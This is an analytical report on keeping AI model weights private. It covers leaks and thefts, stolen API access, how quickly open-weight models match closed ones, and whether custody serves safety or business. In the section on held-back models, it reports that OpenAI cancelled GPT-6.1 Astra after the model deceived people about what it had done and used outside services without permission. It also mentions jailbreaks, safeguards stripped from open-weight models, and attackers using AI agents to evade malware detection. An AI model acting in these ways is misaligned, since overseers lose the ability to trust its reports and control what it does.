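Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, which looked promising until they found a way to realign the pieces. A hidden watermark recording when and where a copy was in use worked best. It added little overhead and survived further training, although they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak or take the culprit to court, but it can't disable a stolen copy.

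### Leaks by people who had permission

The best-known leaks happened without a break-in to a developer's servers. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. By early March someone had posted the weights online, and Meta could no longer recall them.

In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online in the same way. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. RAND cites both leaks and counts at least one, perhaps both, as the permanent loss of a model that was then among the best.

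Both developers had given working copies to people outside the company, as a developer does when it sells a model for customers to run on their own machines. The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of holders. If a hypothetical 50 customers each had a 1% chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. Because a single leak is enough to lose control of the model, a developer can trust each of its customers and still expect to lose control. Hosted-only access removes most of these holders, but the cloud partners remain.

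### Break-ins and stolen access in 2026

In a more recent case, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for others and has more than 10,000 customers, found intruders in its systems on October 6, 2026. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals got in again on October 24 through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. The criminals took billing records, login secrets, datasets and other AI-related data.

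The stolen data included some customers' model weights. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, called them incomplete, while *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, called them unfinished. The difference matters because part of a file may be useless, while a model that hasn't finished training may work quite well. Neither article named the models. The breach is good evidence that weights are at risk wherever a host keeps them, but it does not show that anyone stole a leading closed model.

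The criminals' main aim seems to have been to steal and resell access to AI models, a practice called LLMjacking. 林 cited research from Google's security teams that put the fraudulent charges at up to $100,000 in a day. The thieves are using a model that still runs on someone else's servers, so the host can cancel the stolen key, and a recall would cut off the thieves along with everybody else.

Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. They could use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, but the reported breach involved only use of the model, so Anthropic could still withdraw it. The failure reflects badly on Anthropic's vetting of access, but it is weaker evidence about the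 security of the weights, which have separate protections.

### Why few known thefts proves little

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of the complete weights of a leading hosted-only model, but such a theft could happen without becoming public. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and if it does, it may prefer not to tell its customers. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology, but the public learned of this only the following year. Such know-how is even easier to take than weights, since a brief conversation can be enough to pass it on, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out.

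The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because somebody posted the files. A state that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret and use the model. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Most long-running intrusions of this type go undiscovered for years.

Suppose that five thefts had taken place and that each had a 10% chance of becoming public. There would be a 59% chance that none was publicly known. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, that figure would be 3%. An absence of publicly known thefts is therefore good evidence that nobody who would publish or sell the weights has stolen them, but it does little to rule out theft by an intelligence agency.

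Alibaba would have had little reason to collect 151 million exchanges with Claude for distillation if it already had the weights of an equally good Claude model. The same applies to the other companies that Anthropic accused of distillation, so these companies probably did not have such weights. An intelligence agency could still have a copy without sharing it with them.

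## Measurements of how soon others reach the same capability

A developer that prevented all theft and distillation of its model would still lose exclusive control of a capability once another laboratory worked out how to build it. Keeping the weights private can't prevent this, because the second laboratory doesn't need them. A recall meant to stop misuse has to happen before then, and several research groups have tried to measure how long other laboratories take to reach the same capability.

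### How methods travel

Much of the knowledge needed to build a language model is public. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all such models, in a 2017 paper. Free software such as PyTorch handles much of the training. A laboratory that can't afford to train a model from scratch can download an open-weight model and improve it.

A researcher who changes employers has to leave documents behind but still remembers which experiments failed, and that can save the new employer months. Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI left and founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

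People steal methods as well as model weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to US prosecutors, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The indictment says he avoided detection partly by pasting text into a note-taking app on his work laptop and turning the notes into PDF files. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together. It would help someone build a data centre for training models, but it did not include a finished model. The case is poor evidence of how much time a competitor saves through such theft, because prosecutors did not have to show that anybody had built anything with the files.

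Other methods may be harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could dominate in an area where they train models directly on feedback from live users. A rival with a full description of that method might still lack the users needed to apply it.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

A laboratory can learn something useful just from hearing that a method works. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI showed that the model's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to reason, but it kept the details of the training secret and hid the model's original reasoning from users.

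DeepSeek showed an early reasoning model in November 2024 and published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the R1 release 130 days after that of OpenAI's o1-preview. *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

DeepSeek gave its model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for getting them right. It had published its learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it didn't get the technique from OpenAI's announcement, though the announcement was a strong reason to spend money on it. Moonshot described a similar model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day that R1 came out, which suggests that more than one laboratory had been close to matching o1.

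DeepSeek also explained its method, so the next developer had less to work out. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley had spent about $30 on computing to reproduce the effect in a small model that solved number puzzles.

If OpenAI had withdrawn o1 in December 2024 after finding a dangerous flaw, DeepSeek would probably still have finished R1 at about the same time. OpenAI could have stopped serving o1, but other laboratories already knew its results.

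### How researchers measure the lag

Raschka measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He counts from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to the day the open-weight model's files became public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

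By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by the same method, because Fable 5.1 was a month older and no open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score. This kind of lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly. The useful figure for recall is 64 days, which is how long Anthropic had exclusive control of Fable 5.1's level of ability before an open-weight model reached it.

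Using its own index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged behind state-of-the-art closed models by three months on average. Edwards and Emberson (2026) updated that estimate for models since January 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

Researchers have studied cybersecurity more closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also tested them on simulated company networks. Fully breaking into one of these networks takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

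In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* gave Epoch AI's estimate for the same field. It used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly on building exploits (Ho 2026, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*). The top open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

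### Why the estimates differ

How far a model lags behind others can vary widely depending on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page that tracks 324 open models, compares Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 with closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested GLM-5.2.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
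|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Long tasks seem to show a larger lag than short ones. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because AISI has fewer simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Either problem would be an obstacle for someone hoping to automate a whole attack.

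The lag also depends on the subject tested, though not in a consistent direction. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American hacking test, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. A gap in scores can't be converted directly into months. Closed models had improved very quickly that spring, so a model only a few months behind could have a much lower score.

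A laboratory can also train its model on problems like those in a public benchmark, and so may match a closed model's score before it matches the model's usefulness in real work. Unfamiliar tests should be less affected. Epoch AI asked models to work out the state of half-built IKEA furniture from photographs, a task few developers can have trained for, and found open-weight models about seven months behind. That fits the suspicion that well-known tests understate the lag, but open-weight models may simply be weaker at interpreting pictures. AISI's tests could overstate the lag, since its staff made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

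All the estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between what two companies know how to build can be larger than the gap between their products. This doesn't give a developer more time for a recall, because people outside the company can't misuse a hosted model before its release, and the catch-up time in the harm calculation is measured from the release date.

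A developer may also lose its lead to another developer's closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026, and AISI found them comparable on its narrow tasks. Most of the estimates leave out closed rivals. The rival developer can ban a hacker's account or tighten its classifiers, so its model is a less dependable substitute than a downloaded file, but a hacker who finds a jailbreak for it may not need the file.

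### Whether the gap is closing

The measured lag between closed and open models depends heavily on the method. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored models against the best one of their period, because older tests no longer separate strong models from weak ones. It found that open models did not overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than 16 months after OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind the most recent closed model it could match. Both could be right, because SemiAnalysis measured how long an old model's lead lasted, and a big enough improvement can overtake several generations of closed models at once.

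On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap was widest at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and has since shrunk to 2–3.5 months. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months to four. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap had clearly narrowed, from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It uses data from the research group METR on the length of tasks, measured by the time a person would need, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and two growth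 rates fitted to a short history are a weak basis for such a forecast. Other measures don't show the gap shrinking that steadily.

AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large advances in hacking that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic on September 29, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had first announced this ability in Mythos Preview five months earlier. The five-month gap doesn't contradict Barry's six to seven months, because a model can acquire an ability without matching the skill of the first model that had it.

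AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's new simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9. AISI concluded in December that the gap had stayed broadly the same. Open-weight models have not clearly narrowed it since the summer, but they matched an unusually large advance after about the usual delay.

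### Falling costs for followers and leaders

Training a model to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper as researchers find better methods. Suppose that the computing required falls threefold a year and that the price of computing stays the same. A run that costs $1 billion today would then cost:

$1 billion ÷ 3² = about $111 million after two years

$1 billion ÷ 3⁴ = about $12 million after four years

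A threefold fall each year is close to the most widely used estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold fall each year. At that rate, the $1 billion run would cost $125 million after two years, and the range gives costs from $36 million to $305 million. Amodei guessed in a January 2025 essay that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year, which would make the cost about $63 million. The threefold figure is a reasonable central assumption for present methods, although the best systematic data behind it predate models like o1.

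Cheaper chips reduce the bill further. A follower also avoids much of the leader's spending on failed experiments.

But the fall in the computing needed to match a given capability can't explain the short lags by itself. If that requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a laboratory six months behind would still need 58% of the leader's computing. Some open-weight developers seem to need far less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error.

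Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative", so the true ratio could be quite different. Moonshot may also have been unusually efficient, learned from other models' answers or done better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Another pair in the data shows the same pattern. Epoch AI's estimate for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 is about an eighth of its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored almost the same and was only three months older.

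Cheaper training helps the leaders too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects. Under the "access effect", more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. Under the "performance effect", each developer gets a better model for the same money. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion, a follower spends $100 million, and training efficiency triples in a year. The follower can then build what would have cost $300 million a year earlier, and the leader can build what would have cost $3 billion. The leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute, but the follower is closer to matching the model the leader could build a year earlier.

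They conclude that the biggest spenders will tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, even while older abilities spread. This is a good argument against assuming that open-weight models must eventually catch up. It depends on more computing power continuing to produce better models, and on the leaders keeping some of their improvements to themselves or at least finding them as fast as others do.

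For recall, this means a developer may gain a period of exclusive control with each model it releases, but only a temporary one. If some level of hacking ability is enough to cripple a hospital, a better model at the leading laboratory won't make that level less dangerous once others have reached it.

### What the measured gaps do to a recall

The table shows the misuse calculation using the estimates and the same invented figures as before (90% of the harmful use within the developer's reach, 10 units of harm a month and an immediate recall).

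| Estimate | Catch-up time, months | Harm avoided if noticed after 1 month | Harm avoided if noticed after 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 matched by Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 2.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Epoch AI's average, general ability | 4 | 27 | 18 |
| Mythos 5 matched by Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | 4.9 | 35 | 26 |
| AISI's July range, hacking | 4–7 | 27–54 | 18–45 |
| Barry's estimate, hacking | 6–7 | 45–54 | 36–45 |

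Most of these estimates therefore imply that a recall within a month or two can still prevent a good deal of misuse, and all of them imply that a recall after seven months would prevent none. The hacking estimates are the most relevant to the fears about Fable 5, and they leave more time for a recall than the general estimates do.

These measurements are averages or comparisons of whole models, and other models can catch up much sooner on particular requests. In June 2026, Anthropic tested the technique that had led to the suspension of Fable 5 and found that models already on sale could do the same thing. A regulator considering a recall would learn more from running the worrying request on existing open-weight models than from looking up the average lag.

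Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that month that freely available models had caught up. He read a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies as an admission that nobody could restrict powerful hacking tools to people with good intentions any longer. He is probably right about the long run. But there is still a delay of four to seven months, and on AISI's new networks no open-weight model matched Mythos 5 until November.

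In biology, others may catch up sooner. Zhang describes tests from August 2025 in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Withdrawing the closed model would have done little to keep that knowledge from anyone. But the tests cover only part of the work of making a weapon, so the closed model might still have been ahead in other parts.

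People who can only run models on a home computer would need longer to switch. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of leading models within a year. If amateurs had to wait 12 months for such a model, a recall after one month would avoid 99 units of harm. But they can often rent time on a larger open-weight model from a hosting company. AISI estimated that, at listed prices, one long attempt on a simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The hosting company could refuse such customers, but cost alone is unlikely to deter them.

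These deadlines do not apply to a defect that only one model has, so correcting that defect is equally valuable whether rivals catch up in two months or seven.

### Copied, learned or invented

The measurements record when an open-weight model reached a certain score, but not how its developer achieved it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability may come from published research, Claude's answers, its developer's own inventions or, most likely, a mixture of these. US agencies say Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K3 partly on data from Fable 5, but they have not published a version trained without that data for comparison.

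The cause matters because a recall can slow some followers and not others. Suppose Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5.1 after a month. If Moonshot had depended on Fable's answers, and finding another teacher model had delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro by one month, the harm avoided in the first row of the table would have risen from 10 to 19. If Moonshot had relied on its own experiments, the recall would not have delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro.

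The Mythos models come closest to testing whether a follower needs direct access to the leading model's answers to catch up. Only approved customers could use them, and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 by September. Open-weight models still reached comparable hacking ability about five months after each Mythos model, close to the usual lag, which suggests that direct access isn't necessary. However, the public could use Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's abilities behind stronger safeguards, so the test isn't clean. Anthropic also says that Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.3, collected answers from the older Claude Opus 4.6. If so, Zhipu gained some of GLM-5.3's ability by copying a weaker model and must have gained the rest another way.

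## Whether custody has served safety or the developers' business

As long as a developer's models are ahead of open-weight ones, it can use custody both to protect people and to charge for something customers can't get elsewhere. Developers usually defend custody as a safety measure, while critics see a business choice that the companies present as caution. Outsiders can't know executives' motives, but they can examine how a company has used its control, especially when safety and profit conflicted.

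### How hosting protects a business

A developer that hosts its model recovers the cost of training by charging for use. Suppose a model cost $500 million to develop and earns $5 above running costs on every million tokens. The developer breaks even after selling 100 trillion tokens. If it published the weights, other companies could sell the same model without paying to train it. If their competition cut the margin to 50 cents, the developer would have to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to break even.

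Companies treat model weights as property. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, quotes an April 2026 quarterly filing that lists model weights, along with source code, as "valuable intellectual property".

Custody also helps developers keep customers. A business that has adapted its software to one model can't take the model with it if it leaves, so it has to repeat that work for another. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of closed models can use customers' feedback and conversation logs to improve later versions, while developers of open models generally have no such records. A host can also cut off rivals that it catches copying its model's answers.

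Several critics have suggested that safety is a cover for the developers' business interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. France's AI and Digital Council suspects large technology companies of exaggerating the dangers. *Dario's weird race to the top* (2026), an essay by a self-described believer in Anthropic, calls the company's reasons for building powerful AI "convenient".

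LeCun's employer had its own interest, since it published open-weight models. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission raised a narrower concern, that deals between cloud companies and AI developers could make it costlier for the developers to change clouds. Their warning was about market concentration and isn't evidence that anyone keeps weights private under false pretences.

The essay also doubts that OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2 as too dangerous to release was meaningful. OpenAI may have overestimated the danger, but it published the full weights nine months later, which a company that was only protecting a product would have had little reason to do.

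Critics are right that hosting would make commercial sense even if AI were perfectly safe, so a developer's decision to keep custody of its models is almost no evidence of its motives. Hosting revenue also pays for safety staff and monitoring, so a developer could sincerely want hosting for both the income and the safety.

### What developers catch

The best argument that custody serves safety is that a host can see how people use its model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report that also accused seven developers of distillation, describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer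 detected it. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no developer could have monitored its use or cut it off.

Casper and colleagues report that users have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans. It reported 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for January to June 2026.

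The ban total covers more than dangerous use. In August 2025 the company described these as bans for breaking its usage policy, but its description now also includes breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and its rules about which regions it serves. The eightfold rise within six months therefore doesn't show that dangerous use rose as much. A reseller that opens 20,000 accounts so that a Chinese developer can copy Claude would add 20,000 bans to the total, and those bans protect Anthropic's business at least as much as they protect the public. Some bans are also mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed its decision in 42,000 cases, or just over 10%.

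A much smaller group of accounts is more informative about safety. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only cases with enough detail for a full assessment. About two thirds used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Anthropic rated 33% of the users in the first six months as medium risk or higher, and 56% in the second six. Either attackers became more dangerous despite the bans, or the company got better at finding the dangerous ones.

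Anthropic says the study helped it design safeguards that now block some of this activity on its most capable models. The September report offers some support for this claim, since it includes no cases of malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the nine months covered, and Anthropic can report only what it detects.

Bans can also come too late. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. In another case, they used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

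OpenAI's reports give a similar picture. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks in the 20 months to October 2025. The next edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so one company's ban may only send them to another. Seeing the traffic isn't always enough to catch misuse, either. According to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp.

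Outsiders can confirm some of these accounts. In July 2026 Microsoft described the same method of attacking hotel guests' Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributed to the Russian group. But an investigator would need Anthropic's logs to determine how much Claude contributed to an attack, and nobody outside the company can count the misuse it missed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), based on interviews with practitioners, recommends treating developers' safety disclosures like any other interested party's account of itself, even when the details are accurate.

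The misuse reports are good evidence that developers use their custody to find and stop real attackers, though it is hard to tell from them how much harm this prevents.

### What it cost to hold models back

Developers gave up something more visible in autumn 2026, when three of them delayed or cancelled work on their strongest models.

OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to hide what it had and hadn't done, and had used outside services without permission, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

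Cancelling the model was a sacrifice, because people expected it to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI also gave up the chance to announce it at its developer conference the next day. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and GPT-6.1 Sol came out the same week, so OpenAI still had new products to sell. An agent that lies about its work is also a bad product, and a company that cared only about profit might have cancelled it to avoid complaints and lawsuits.

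Google's restriction was much shorter. On September 30, Google announced that only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use Gemini 4 Argon, to keep hackers from misusing it (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Subscribers to its most expensive plan were to get access next, once Google was satisfied that the model was robust (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). On October 13, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

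The thirteen-day delay gave defenders some time to look for flaws in their own systems, though many organisations take longer to install a fix. The delay probably cost Google little, and software companies often launch products in stages for ordinary reasons. Google may have finished its safety work in that time, but the delay is weak evidence that it was willing to lose money for safety.

Anthropic's announcement on November 30 covered several decisions that some news reports merged into one. The six-week delay, from November to January, applied to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company wanted more time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges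 AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that pretraining was delayed until at least January.

Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted both measures but treated the six weeks as a delay to the release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) focused on the release pause, which has no announced end date.

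One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anybody could know that the delay wasn't "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another reader replied that the company was also moving many researchers from building models to safety work. That is better evidence of a commitment to safety than the delay alone, because reassigned staff can't keep building models while they do safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff and was moving more than 100 others.

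Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, less than two weeks after they had begun trading. Investors may have thought that caution would protect the company's reputation, or they may have reacted to something else, so one morning's price is weak evidence of why Amodei acted. The company also had critics to answer, because a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days before its stock market debut that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

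An earlier decision probably hurt Anthropic's business more. Amodei said in October that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, given in reply to a critic, but four months is a long time when open-weight models catch up in four to seven, and Anthropic could easily have sold the models earlier.

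### No voluntary recall of a popular model

All these decisions came before a model reached the general public. Cancelling a launch disappoints customers, whereas a recall breaks software they already use and may send them to a competitor permanently. A recall also forces the company to admit that it released something it shouldn't have.

No developer is publicly known to have voluntarily withdrawn a successful model from everyone because of misuse when doing so clearly hurt the developer. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update comes closest, but the previous version was ready to replace it. The government ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 and, as *AI #173* notes, also set the condition for the model's return.

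Developers have given up some paying customers. Amodei's list of nine costly decisions includes turning away companies under Chinese control. This lost Anthropic revenue and may have kept powerful AI from a rival government. It also hindered the companies most likely to distil Claude, which served Anthropic's commercial interest.

The count of zero would be strong evidence against developers if they had often faced a danger that justified a recall. Suppose a developer would recall a popular model in half of such cases. The chance of no recall would be 50% after one case and about 3% after five. Outsiders don't know how many such cases there have been. In June, Anthropic had decent evidence that the known jailbreak of Fable 5 added little danger, so its objection to the order doesn't prove that it put profit first.

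Developers may also have dealt with some cases by quietly tightening a classifier. The lack of voluntary recalls leaves it uncertain what a developer would do if only a complete withdrawal would work, and gives no reason for confidence that the developer would act in time.

### What outsiders can't study

Keeping weights private also harms safety by limiting research. A researcher with only API access can see a model deceive a user, but can't examine the internal calculations that produced the deception. Kapoor and colleagues note that a host's filters can block other studies, such as simulations of online behaviour that need to include abusive comments.

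Open-weight models give researchers some of the access that closed models don't. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Several experiments on protecting closed models from theft and distillation used open-weight Qwen models.

How much safety research loses when developers withhold a model's weights depends on whether findings from open models apply to closed ones. If both kinds fail in similar ways, a researcher can learn nearly as much from an open model a few months behind the leaders. But studying another model won't reveal a dangerous fault that only the newest closed model has. Even with the weights, a researcher tracing a bias to its source needs the training data, which developers of open-weight models often withhold.

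The developer of a closed model also decides alone what behaviour is acceptable. A mistake in that decision affects every product built on the model, and the developer will correct it only if it accepts that it was a mistake. Kapoor and colleagues compare this concentration of risk to Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that threatened a huge number of computers because so many used similar processors.

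Their paper is from February 2024, and some of its authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which all had a stake in open models. Its judgement that there was too little evidence to measure the added danger of open weights is now dated, because models have become much better at hacking. The argument about outside research is less dated, since it doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

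Defenders of custody reply that a developer can admit vetted researchers without giving everyone the weights. Johnson reported that Anthropic had given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Such access can be better than downloading the weights, because evaluators can study a model before its release and while the developer can still change it. Developers could also let other researchers run experiments on a model's internal workings without allowing them to copy the weights.

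But a few evaluators can't pursue as many ideas as thousands of independent researchers. The developer also chooses whom to admit and might be tempted to exclude its harshest critics. Vetted access would answer the objection much better if an independent body selected some of the researchers and they could publish without the developer's approval. The developer could still ask them to delay publication while it fixed a dangerous flaw.

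### What would separate the two motives

Anthropic's stated strategy is to make safety profitable. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company wants "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. If this strategy works, the same delay can protect the public and bring in business. Profiting from the delay would then not prove that Anthropic acted in bad faith, but the delay would also be little evidence of what the company would do if safety stopped being profitable.

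An action helps distinguish the two motives only if one makes it much more likely than the other does. Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to put safety or business first. If a safety-first company is one and a half times as likely as a business-first one to announce a six-week delay, the announcement raises the observer's confidence that the company puts safety first from 50% to 60%. If a safety-first company is ten times as likely to recall a profitable model before anyone complains, such a recall raises that confidence from 50% to 91%.

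| Situation | More likely if safety comes first | More likely if business comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models have overtaken an old closed model | The developer publishes the old weights or explains what danger remains | It keeps them private without a specific reason |
| A safeguard drives paying customers to a rival | It keeps the safeguard unless tests show that it does little | It loosens the safeguard to win them back |
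| Staff find a serious fault in a popular model | It restricts the model before the public notices | It waits for complaints or an order |
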